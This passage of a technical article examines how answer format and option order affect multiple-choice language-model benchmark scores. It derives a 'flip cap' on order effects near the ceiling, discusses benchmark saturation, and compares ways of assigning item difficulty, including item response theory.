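# Difficulty Tiers and Answer-Format Sensitivity in Language Model Benchmarks

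## Answer formats, difficulty and the ceiling of a benchmark

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Many of the best-known benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Scores on these depend on the model's knowledge, but also on whether the prompt includes the answer options, what order they are in, which letters label them, and how a program extracts a choice from the model's output. These details have little effect on questions that are easy for the model, so a benchmark of mostly easy questions can make a model look less sensitive to them than it is.

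In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) gave Phi-3-mini, a small open model, a question from ARC-Easy, a collection of real grade-school science questions. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. They asked it four times, rotating the options one place each time so that each option appeared once at every letter. The model answered A every time, whichever option was there.

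| A | B | C | D | Phi-3-mini's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) | right |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) | wrong |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) | wrong |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) | wrong |

Each question earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. If the evaluator runs only the original order, the radiator question adds a full mark. If the evaluator averages over the four orders, the question adds a quarter of a mark. The score is the same whether a mark came from a model that would choose "heat" in any position or from one that would choose whichever option is listed at A.

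Even in the three orders where Phi-3-mini got the radiator question wrong, though, it gave the correct option, heat, probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32. The option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, which left practically nothing for the other two. Solar, for example, received 0.56 at A and almost nothing at D. The model had narrowed the question down to the right option and whichever option came first, and it gave the first one more probability. Marking answers only as right or wrong does not record this partial knowledge.

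### Parts of an item, and four ways to read an answer

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, describe a multiple-choice question as a question plus a set of choices. One choice is correct, and the others are distractors, plausible wrong options that should catch particular misunderstandings. An item consists of the question, its options and its correct answer. The letters belong to positions in the list, not to the options, so they stay in place when the options change order.

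The answer format covers both how the model must answer and how the evaluator reads the answer. There are four common arrangements.

In the letter probability method, the evaluator shows the model a question with lettered options and ends the prompt with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the evaluator takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as its answer. Ok and colleagues read Phi-3-mini's answers this way. The method takes little compute, but it needs access to the probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on fables, could use it for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested.

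The alternative for such models is to have the model write a reply and use a program to find the letter in it. The rule for finding the letter is then part of the format. When Ok and colleagues let models reason before answering, their program took the last explicit statement of an answer. If there was none, it took the last standalone letter, and if it found neither, it marked the item unusable. The letter found in the reply need not match the one the other method gives. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two differed more than 60% of the time on one dataset of subjective questions. That rate is probably unusually high, since subjective questions have no correct answer for both methods to agree on.

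Scoring completions removes the need for answer letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running evaluations. The prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator adds each option in turn after "Answer:". The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. The order of the options cannot affect the result, because the prompt never lists them together. However, longer options are less probable simply because they are longer, so evaluators have to choose between correcting for length and correcting for how probable each option would be without the question. The format also doesn't suit options such as "none of the above", which make no sense on their own.

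In free response the model sees no options and writes its own answer. Asked about the radiator, it might write "heat", "thermal energy" or "infrared radiation", and someone has to decide which of these count. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use a method they call answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the reply matches a reference answer. They argue that free response is also a different task, because producing a right answer takes a different skill from telling it apart from wrong ones. In their example, DeepSeek v3 picks the correct option but answers the same question wrongly when the options are removed. Balepur and colleagues point out that some questions, such as those beginning "Which of these best", cannot be converted to free response because they need their options.

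Answer format can change a score substantially. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, Gu and colleagues found two published results for the same model, Llama-3 8B: 60.2% with scored completions and 78.6% with lettered options. In their own runs, the larger Llama-3 70B scored 69.0% and 93.7%, so it made nearly five times as many errors with scored completions. Weak models do better with scored completions. The weakest eight of their 15 models beat chance on ARC-Challenge in that format but did little better than chance with lettered options. One model, OLMo-7B-0424, began to handle lettered options only after about 400 billion tokens of training.

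OLMES therefore runs both formats and keeps the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does the same. This is a fair way to compare small and large models, but the headline score then hides the gap between the two formats, which is the result that matters to anyone studying format effects.

### Why multiple choice became standard

Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's 1914 reading test for Kansas schools. The US Army tried it at scale in its 1917 intelligence tests, and machine scoring, developed with IBM, later removed the need to mark by hand. Researchers in language processing first borrowed questions from human exams and then wrote their own. Like schools, they chose the format for its grading, which Chandak and colleagues describe as fast, objective and easy to automate.

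Because multiple choice is convenient, benchmarks rely on it more than ordinary use of language models would justify. By Balepur and colleagues' count, it made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad evaluation suite, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 79% of those on a public leaderboard for open models. They estimate that only 7.2% of the queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything.

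Some older tests are becoming less useful as models saturate them. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index for this reason. A newer index from the firm, for models that make decisions, still uses multiple-choice questions, taken from a collection of expert-written problems called Humanity's Last Exam. It also includes a separate test of whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

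Multiple-choice tests are also used to judge safety. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, describes how WMDP extended the pattern set by MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to hazardous knowledge. An evaluator who is reassured by a low score on such a test needs to know that the format did not cause it, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it critical to ask whether format sensitivity carries over to safety benchmarks.

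### Ability and dependence on format

A benchmark score depends on both the model's ability and the way the evaluator asks the questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly the answer format can distort a measurement of ability. On MMLU in its original order, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% and GPT-3.5-turbo 67.2%. The researchers then moved every correct answer to A, keeping the questions, options and models the same. LLaMA-30B rose to 68.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo slipped to 65.3%, which put the weaker model ahead. With every correct answer at D, LLaMA-30B fell to 41.2%.

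Two kinds of behaviour underlie such swings. Selection bias is a preference for certain letters or positions regardless of their content. Order sensitivity is a change in the chosen content when the same options are reordered. Phi-3-mini's four answers to the radiator item show order sensitivity, because its choice went from heat to electrical to solar to light. They also suggest selection bias, but establishing that would require a lean towards the same letters over many items. A model can also be order-sensitive with little selection bias, if its changing answers are spread roughly evenly across the letters.

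A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. If it picked solar in all four orders, it would show no order sensitivity on the item, but it would be wrong four times instead of three. Accuracy and format dependence therefore need separate figures.

### What happens near the ceiling

The ceiling of a benchmark is the region near a perfect score, where scores have little room to reflect better models or format effects. For example, the top three scores on Vals AI's now archived *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard on 1 September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%.

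Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed, which may be well below 100%. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60. They warn that models with such similar scores may still differ in robustness, among other things.

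Chandak and colleagues report that benchmarks close to saturation as multiple choice leave more room for improvement when models must write the answer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers and 31 with open ones. The results are compatible because Chandak and colleagues changed the format of the same questions, while Akhtar and colleagues compared different benchmarks. Removing the answer options can make a given test harder, but it doesn't follow that open-ended tests take longer to saturate.

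High scores leave little room for order effects, because a model that chooses different content when the options are reordered must be wrong in at least one of the orders. If a model scores 97% and barely reacts to reordering, its stability is therefore hard to interpret. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) take an optimistic view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. Across several models and datasets, they found that consistency over equivalent inputs rises with task performance. They conclude that robustness comes naturally once a model has mastered a task, and suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately.

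This seems right for the mastered task, and useful to anyone who wants to deploy a model on it. But they also found that robustness depends mainly on competence at the particular task and much less on the model itself. If so, robustness on easy questions is poor evidence of robustness on hard ones, where the same model may lack that competence. This is a reason to measure format effects at several levels of difficulty.

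A difficulty tier is a group of items of similar difficulty that the evaluator analyses separately. A dataset's name is a weak guide to an item's tier, as the radiator question from ARC-Easy shows. For an example of what is lost without tiers, suppose that an evaluator runs a benchmark in two formats and takes the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, as the format effect. Nine in ten items are easy for the model, and the rest are split evenly between medium and hard.

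| Tier | Share of items | Format effect in the tier | Contribution to the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1 point | 0.90 |
| Medium | 5% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| Hard | 5% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| All items | 100% | | 1.65 |

The overall effect is 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.65 points. Most readers would overlook an effect that small, but it is six times as large on the hard items. If the benchmark were divided equally among the three tiers, the same model with the same effects would show 5.33 points. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. It would also shrink as models improved and more items became easy for them, even if the effect on the remaining hard items stayed at 10 points.

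A second model with an effect of 1.65 points in every tier would produce the same headline result. The two models would suit work that resembles the easy items equally well but would differ greatly on anything harder.

The example assumes that format effects grow steadily with difficulty, which is not necessarily true when the measure is accuracy. Suppose a model cannot solve the hardest items and answers A to all of them. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it scores 25% in every rotation. The format effect on accuracy is then zero, even though each rotation changes the content of the option it picks on every item.

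## Checking whether a benchmark is too easy to show a format effect

The largest order effect a benchmark could show for a given model depends on how many options each item has and how often the model is right. Ok and colleagues use both to derive the flip cap, an upper limit on the flip rate. The flip rate is the share of items on which the content of the model's chosen option changes across the orders tested. The radiator question counts as one flipping item because Phi-3-mini chose four different options in four orders.

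### The flip cap

Suppose a test has N items with K options each, and the evaluator asks every item in all K rotations. The model gives N × K answers. If A is its accuracy averaged over all of these answers, then N × K × (1 − A) of them are wrong. Each item has only one correct option, so a model that changes its choice on an item must be wrong at least once. There cannot be more flipping items than wrong answers, and dividing by N gives

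flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A).

The flip rate cannot exceed 100% either, so the cap is min(1, K(1 − A)).

A model with 98% average accuracy that answers each of 1,000 four-option items four times gives 4,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong. If each error falls on a different item, 80 items flip, or 8%. If some items have several errors, fewer items flip.

| Average accuracy | Cap with 2 options | Cap with 4 options | Cap with 10 options |
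|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 98% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With four options, accuracy stops limiting the flip rate at 75% and below. With ten options this happens at 90%.

A ten-option test therefore seems to leave more room at the same accuracy, but only because each item is asked ten times instead of four. The extra room helps only if the model makes few errors on each flipping item. A model that always picks the letter A on an item is right once and wrong K − 1 times. At 98% accuracy on 1,000 four-option items, the model makes 80 errors, which allows at most 26 such items, or 2.6% of the test. With ten options it makes 200 errors, but each such item accounts for nine of them, so the limit is about 2.2%, and ten options are no better than four for detecting a strong preference for one letter near the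 ceiling.

The accuracy in the formula has to be the average over the rotations. A published score usually comes from one order and can be far from that average, so a cap calculated from it is only a first guess. For example, if every correct answer in a benchmark is at A, a model that always answers A scores 100% in the original order, but its average over four rotations is 25% and it flips on every item.

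K in the formula is the number of orders tested. An evaluator who runs all 24 orders of four options must multiply the error rate by 24, which gives a cap of 48% at 98% accuracy. As Ok and colleagues point out, the flip rate over the rotations cannot exceed the flip rate over all possible orders. A low flip rate from four rotations doesn't rule out changes in the other 20 orders.

### What the flip rate implies for accuracy

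If the model chooses the same answer to an item in every rotation, that item adds the same amount to each score. Only items where its answer changes can make the scores differ, so the accuracies under any two rotations differ by at most the flip rate.

In the example with 98% average accuracy and four options, the largest possible difference is 8 points. That would happen if all 80 errors fell in one rotation, which would score 92% while the other three scored 100%. Real differences will nearly always be smaller, because errors spread over several rotations partly cancel out.

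The limit works in only one direction. Equal scores in every rotation are not evidence of a low flip rate, because many items can flip without changing accuracy, as in the earlier example of a model that answers A to everything.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on rankings. If two models' scores in one rotation differ by more than the sum of their flip rates, no other rotation can reverse their order. Near the ceiling, scores are often too close to pass this check, so an order effect too small to matter in practice can still decide which model ranks first on a leaderboard. For example, two models averaging 98% and 97% on four-option items have flip rates capped at 8% and 12%, far more than the one point between them.

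### How much of a low flip rate is arithmetic

Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate falls as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95. To see how much of this correlation the cap alone could produce, they divided each flip rate by its cap, then shuffled the scaled rates among model and benchmark pairs with the same number of options. Shuffling breaks any other link with accuracy but keeps the cap in place.

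On four-option tests where the cap was below 100%, the typical correlation was −0.95 in the shuffled data and −0.94 in the real data, so the cap alone is enough to explain the relationship there. At accuracies of 75% or below, where the cap sets no limit, the shuffled correlations centred on zero but the real one was still −0.88. More accurate models therefore seem to be more stable for some reason besides the cap, though the evidence comes from the harder tests.

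Some of the rise in consistency with performance is unavoidable, which affects how to read claims that robustness comes with competence, such as the one by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues in the previous section. The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator rewords a closed question instead of reordering its options. If a new model lowers the flip rate from 12% to 5% and raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, the scaled flip rate goes from 0.60 to 0.63. The new model makes fewer errors, but its flip rate is about the same share of the maximum possible at its accuracy.

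### Why the same disturbance costs fewer points near the top

A high score compresses format effects on accuracy even when it is well below the cap. This is easiest to see with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A model at 98% has odds of 49 to 1, and a model at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the logistic curve converts it back into a probability. That curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same small change in log-odds changes accuracy much less at 98% than at 50%.

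Suppose an awkward format subtracts 0.5 from a model's log-odds of answering correctly, which multiplies its odds by about 0.61. How many percentage points its accuracy drops depends on where it started.

| Accuracy before | Odds before | Odds after | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49.0 | 29.7 | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 11.5 | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 84.5% | 5.5 |
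| 75% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 64.5% | 10.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 37.8% | 12.2 |

The same disturbance lowers accuracy by nearly ten times as many points when the baseline is 50% as when it is 98%. A 1-point effect on an easy benchmark and a 12-point effect on a hard one could therefore be the same size on the log-odds scale, though an evaluator who looks only at points may conclude that the model is far more format-sensitive on hard questions. An analysis of difficulty and format should test effects on both scales.

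The calculation assumes that a format shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every accuracy. This is a convenient starting point, but real formats may not behave this way. The same logistic curve is common in item response theory, a family of statistical models for estimating item difficulty and model ability.

Judging format sensitivity from the overall score also works only when the items are similar in difficulty. A model can score 90% on a benchmark because it has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, or because it has a 99.9% chance on nine in ten items and a 1% chance on the rest. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of each item lowers the score by 5.5 points in the first case but only about 0.1 points in the second, where the chances are so close to 0% or 100% that the shift barely changes them. A mid-range overall score therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is sensitive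 to format.

Guessing similarly compresses scores at the bottom of the range. With four options, a model that knows none of the answers still scores about 25%. If it knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75p. A model that knows 10% of the answers therefore scores 32.5%. If an awkward format lowers the log-odds of knowing an answer by 0.5, the score falls to 29.7%, a loss of only 2.8 points. At p = 50%, the same reduction lowers the score by 9.2 points.

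Very hard items can hide a format effect on accuracy while still producing many flips, most of which reflect guesswork. A model that picked at random each time would choose the same content in all four rotations on only about one item in 64, so it would flip on more than 98% of items.

Adding more easy items can make up for some of the compression, since random error is also smaller near the ceiling. But if an evaluator ran two formats on separate random samples of items, detecting the half-unit shift would take about ten times as many items at 98% accuracy as at 50%, so using harder items is usually more efficient.

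### Saturation is a different measurement

The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues might seem to offer a ready-made list of tests that are too easy. Their saturation index, however, measures how closely the leading models bunch together. For each benchmark they took the difference between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided it by an estimate of its random error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²).

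The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more counts as very high. Of the 29 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7, 14 reached 0.9.

The standard error of a score s on n items is normally √(s(1 − s)/n), but Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. This treats a test with 10,000 items as if it had 100. On such a test, a gap between 96% and 94% would ordinarily be 6.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a real difference. With the square root, the gap is only 0.65 standard errors and the index is 0.66, close to the threshold for high saturation.

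They tested this choice by using the full number of items instead. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

The larger problem with using the formula to choose a test of format effects is that it doesn't account for how far scores are from 100%. If the five best models all scored about 60% on a four-option benchmark, its index would be close to 1, yet there would be no cap on their flip rates. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and distinguish it from true saturation, but they acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. A benchmark can also have a low index because the top models' scores are well spread out, even though the best model already scores 98%.

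Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included other properties, age and test size were the most consistently associated with saturation. Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a larger R for the same gap.

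The closed-ended and open-ended benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation. They were also of similar age, so age is unlikely to explain this result. An evaluator who picks an open-ended benchmark to avoid scores near the maximum still needs to check how difficult its questions are for the model.

### How quickly a hard benchmark becomes easier

A benchmark's age is a poor guide to how much room it leaves for higher scores, as *Humanity's Last Exam* shows. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented its 2,500 expert-written questions in response to models scoring above 90% on tests such as MMLU. They tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly, so the low initial scores were partly a result of how they selected the questions.

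When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). In August 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5. The top score has probably risen since, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a later version of the model with better reasoning. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam as a legacy test and used HLE-Diamond in its main index.

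At 55.5% accuracy, the flip cap would set no limit on four-option questions. But 55.5% is the overall score, and most of the exam has no options to reorder, so the cap has to be calculated from accuracy on the multiple-choice questions alone. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 24% of the 2,158 text-only questions are multiple-choice and the rest require short exact answers. A 10-point order effect on the multiple-choice questions would therefore change the score on the text-only set by only 2.4 points.

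Scores on other difficult tests are even higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A test set with plenty of room to show format effects this year may have very little when used on next year's models.

Easy questions can still be informative if the scoring is strict enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 elementary prompts arranged in groups of four related tasks. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. A few errors can affect many items when each item is asked several times, which is also why the flip cap grows with the number of orders. Ordinary easy questions would probably show a smaller drop, because the study chose starting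 prompts that at least one of five models had failed.

### A check before running the full test

The check takes a small pilot run and a few lines of arithmetic.

1. Decide on the smallest effect that would matter, for example a flip rate of 5%.
2. Run a random sample of the multiple-choice items in all K rotations and average the accuracy.
3. Calculate the flip cap, K(1 − A), and the lower limit for a model that sticks to one letter on every flipping item, K(1 − A)/(K − 1).
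4. Compare both with the effect from the first step.

With four options and a target of 5%, the results might look like this:

| Average accuracy | Flip cap | Limit if the model sticks to one letter | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 1.3% | Add harder items |
| 98% | 8% | 2.7% | Add harder items if letter preference matters |
| 95% | 20% | 6.7% | Usable, with little room for letter preference |
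| 75% | 100% | 33.3% | Usable |

At 99% accuracy, a flip rate below 5% is certain before the test begins, so finding one doesn't show how the model would behave on harder questions. But someone who will use the model only on items like these can be confident that reordering the options will rarely change the answer.

If the evaluator is measuring a change in accuracy, the flip cap is too high, so they should also estimate the likely loss from the log-odds table. A half-unit shift at 98% lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, so to detect a 3-point loss from a shift of that size, the evaluator should use items on which the model scores 95% or lower.

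A comparison of lettered options with another format needs a pilot in both, because a model may score near the ceiling in one format but not in the other. Llama-3 70B, for example, has very different scores on ARC-Challenge in two formats.

The evaluator should repeat the calculation for every model in the study. A benchmark can be suitable for a model that scores 80% and too easy for one that scores 99%, and comparing their flip rates would then mostly show the difference in accuracy. The added items need to be hard enough for the strongest model.

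## Giving each question a difficulty

An evaluator who wants to add harder items has to know which items are hard for models, which may differ from those that are hard for people. Language models fail some tasks that people find easy, such as counting, and answer specialist questions that most people could not. A study of format effects in models therefore needs labels that measure difficulty for models, but several common sources of difficulty labels measure it for people.

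| Source of the label | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or contest level | Where a teacher or organiser placed the question | Nothing, if the dataset includes it |
| Expert judgement | How hard specialists expect people to find it | Slow, paid work on every item |
| Human success rate | How many people in a particular group got it right | A field test, unless exam records exist |
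| Success rate of other models | How many models in a particular group got it right | Running several models, or downloading published results |
| IRT estimate | Difficulty on the same scale as the models' ability | The same answers, usually from more models, and a statistical fit |
| Prediction by a language model | How hard a model expects the item to be, usually for students | One short query per item |

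### Labels that come from people

A question's school grade level is a poor substitute for its measured difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated question difficulty in six datasets, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each. It compared these estimates with human measures such as grade level and expert ratings, and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets. Questions from any one school grade were spread fairly evenly over the range of difficulty for models.

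Simple features of the question are no more dependable. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 on the harder MATH dataset. Contest levels do a little better than most grades. In *RIDE* (2025), their rank correlation with difficulty for 35 models was 0.34.

Expert ratings are flawed even as a measure of difficulty for people. *Structure-Aware Modeling of Multiple-Choice Questions Improves Automatic Difficulty Estimation* (Ortega, Jiménez and colleagues, 2026) describes them as slow, costly and only moderately aligned with measured difficulty, even when the experts are rigorously trained. Success rates are a more direct measure. Ortega and colleagues had them for Chile's university entrance exams, which 150,000 to 200,000 candidates take each year, but a question written for a benchmark has no such data.

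Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, made an early attempt to assign numerical difficulties to a wide range of tasks. For three of their six datasets, they used success rates from mathematics contests and human ratings from a chess site and a programming site. For the other three, which included ARC, they used the results of thousands of language models. They rescaled each dataset's difficulties to between 0 and 1, but a chess puzzle at 0.5 and an ARC question at 0.5 are not equally hard in any useful sense, because the puzzle's difficulty is based on chess players' results and the ARC question's on language models' results.

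Ding and colleagues also asked people which of two questions was harder, and concluded that the model-based difficulties agreed well with human judgement. This seems to contradict the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that, according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues selected the models whose difficulty rankings best matched those of human annotators, which would itself produce some of the agreement. Many of the people surveyed also said they could not easily rank pairs of ARC questions.

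### Asking a language model how hard a question is

A prediction is the easiest difficulty label to get for a new question, but so far the predictions are not very good. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulties calculated from students' answers. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were at a disadvantage on the 38% of questions with figures, because they worked from text descriptions of the figures.

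On average, every model rated the questions as too easy. OpenAI's o3 rated them about 3 points too low, and most of the others about 1 point too low. Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects this, but it can't correct a weak ranking because it leaves the order of the questions unchanged. For the same reason, an evaluator who takes the highest-rated third as the hard tier doesn't need the correction.

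Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, ran a similar test on a large reading and writing exam for college admission, which sorts its questions into easy, medium and hard. GPT-4.1 did best among the language models they prompted, with 62% of its labels correct. On their main measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled questions, reached 0.625. The newer models did badly on the hard questions:

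| Model | Hard items it called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy underestimates how hard students find it. GPT-5's agreement was lower with more reasoning, at 0.20 on its default setting compared with 0.41 on its minimal one. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its agreement from 0.14 to 0.43, but such instructions didn't consistently improve agreement across models. If their explanation is right, difficulty estimates from plain prompting could get worse as models improve.

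Training on exam data is more promising. Ortega and colleagues trained small networks on questions from the Chilean exams, and the best explained 83% of the variation in difficulty in natural sciences and 71% in social sciences. It did better than a version given only the question and the correct answer, so a question's difficulty depends partly on its distractors. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) trained a language model to reproduce the choices of students at different ability levels, and could then approximate the difficulty of questions outside its training data.

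These methods all predict difficulty for students, and difficulty for models seems harder to predict from a question's text. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU test items from the answers of 1,000 open models. A text-encoding model given the question and options explained only about 13% of the variation in difficulty, and the item's subject alone explained just as much. Evaluators will usually have to run models on items to label how difficult they are for models.

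### How item response theory works

Item response theory (IRT) places items and models on one scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the logistic curve from the earlier discussion of log-odds, and θ − b is the log-odds of a right answer. A model whose ability θ equals an item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The evaluator starts with a table of right and wrong answers that has a row for each model and a column for each item, and a program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. Only the difference between θ and b affects the probabilities, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of them. A difficulty of 1.5 from one fit therefore can't be compared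 with 1.5 from another unless the evaluator has put both fits on the same scale.

A model with ability 1 has a σ(3), or 95.3%, chance of correctly answering an easy item with difficulty −2. On a hard item with difficulty 3, its chance is σ(−2), or 11.9%.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. With a = 3 the chances are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models well. With a = 0.2 they are 55% and 45%, so the item barely separates them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this model to results from 102 language models and found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled. A mislabelled item can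 end up in a hard tier because strong models' correct answers are marked wrong.

When items differ in discrimination, they may have no single order of difficulty. Suppose item X has a = 2 and b = 0, while item Y has a = 0.5 and b = 1. A language model with ability −2 gets X right 2% of the time and Y 18% of the time, so X is harder for it. A language model with ability 2 gets X right 98% of the time and Y 62% of the time, so Y is harder for it. The one-parameter model gives every language model the same order, which is less realistic but convenient for building tiers.

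Neither version allows for guessing, so both give a weak enough model almost no chance on a hard item, even when it has options to choose from. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

The natural value of c for random guessing is one divided by the number of options, which can vary a lot within a benchmark. The subtasks of BBH, a set of reasoning problems used in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), have between 2 and 19 options, so c would range from 50% down to about 5%.

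For the model with ability 1, and a discrimination of 1, a 25% floor makes this difference:

| Item | θ − b | Chance with no floor | Chance with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 3 | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Hard (b = 3) | −2 | 11.9% | 33.9% |

The floor adds about 1 point on the easy item and 22 on the hard one. If the evaluator leaves it out of the fit, the hard item will look easier than it is. A success rate of 33.9% would imply a difficulty of about 1.7 instead of 3. A weaker model with ability −2 would score 25.5% on the same item, nearly all of it by guessing, which would imply a difficulty of −0.9.

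Paquin and Jain show that a guessing floor can greatly distort comparisons between models. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of more able models appeared to fall much faster as questions required more reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope of the decline. When they simulated models with a 25% floor and no such pattern, the floor alone produced a correlation of −0.90. After they included the floor in their statistical model, only a small effect remained. The floor could also produce a spurious difficulty-by-format interaction, meaning a format effect whose size differs between tiers.

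For language models, the floor may not come from random guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) lists preferences for certain answers, prompting conventions and memorisation among the other possible causes, and found that adding the floor parameter did not always improve the results. If the answer options stay in one fixed order, a model that answers A whenever it is stuck gets hard items right when the correct answer is at A and wrong otherwise, so no individual item has a 25% floor. Averaging each item's results over the four rotations of its options restores the floor.

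### Why failure rates depend on which models were sampled

The share of models that fail an item is simpler to calculate than an IRT difficulty, but it depends on which models answered. For example, suppose two groups of three models each answer an item with a difficulty of 1, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing.

| Abilities in the group | Chances of a right answer | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
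| −1, 0, 1 | 12%, 27%, 50% | 70% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 73%, 88% | 30% |

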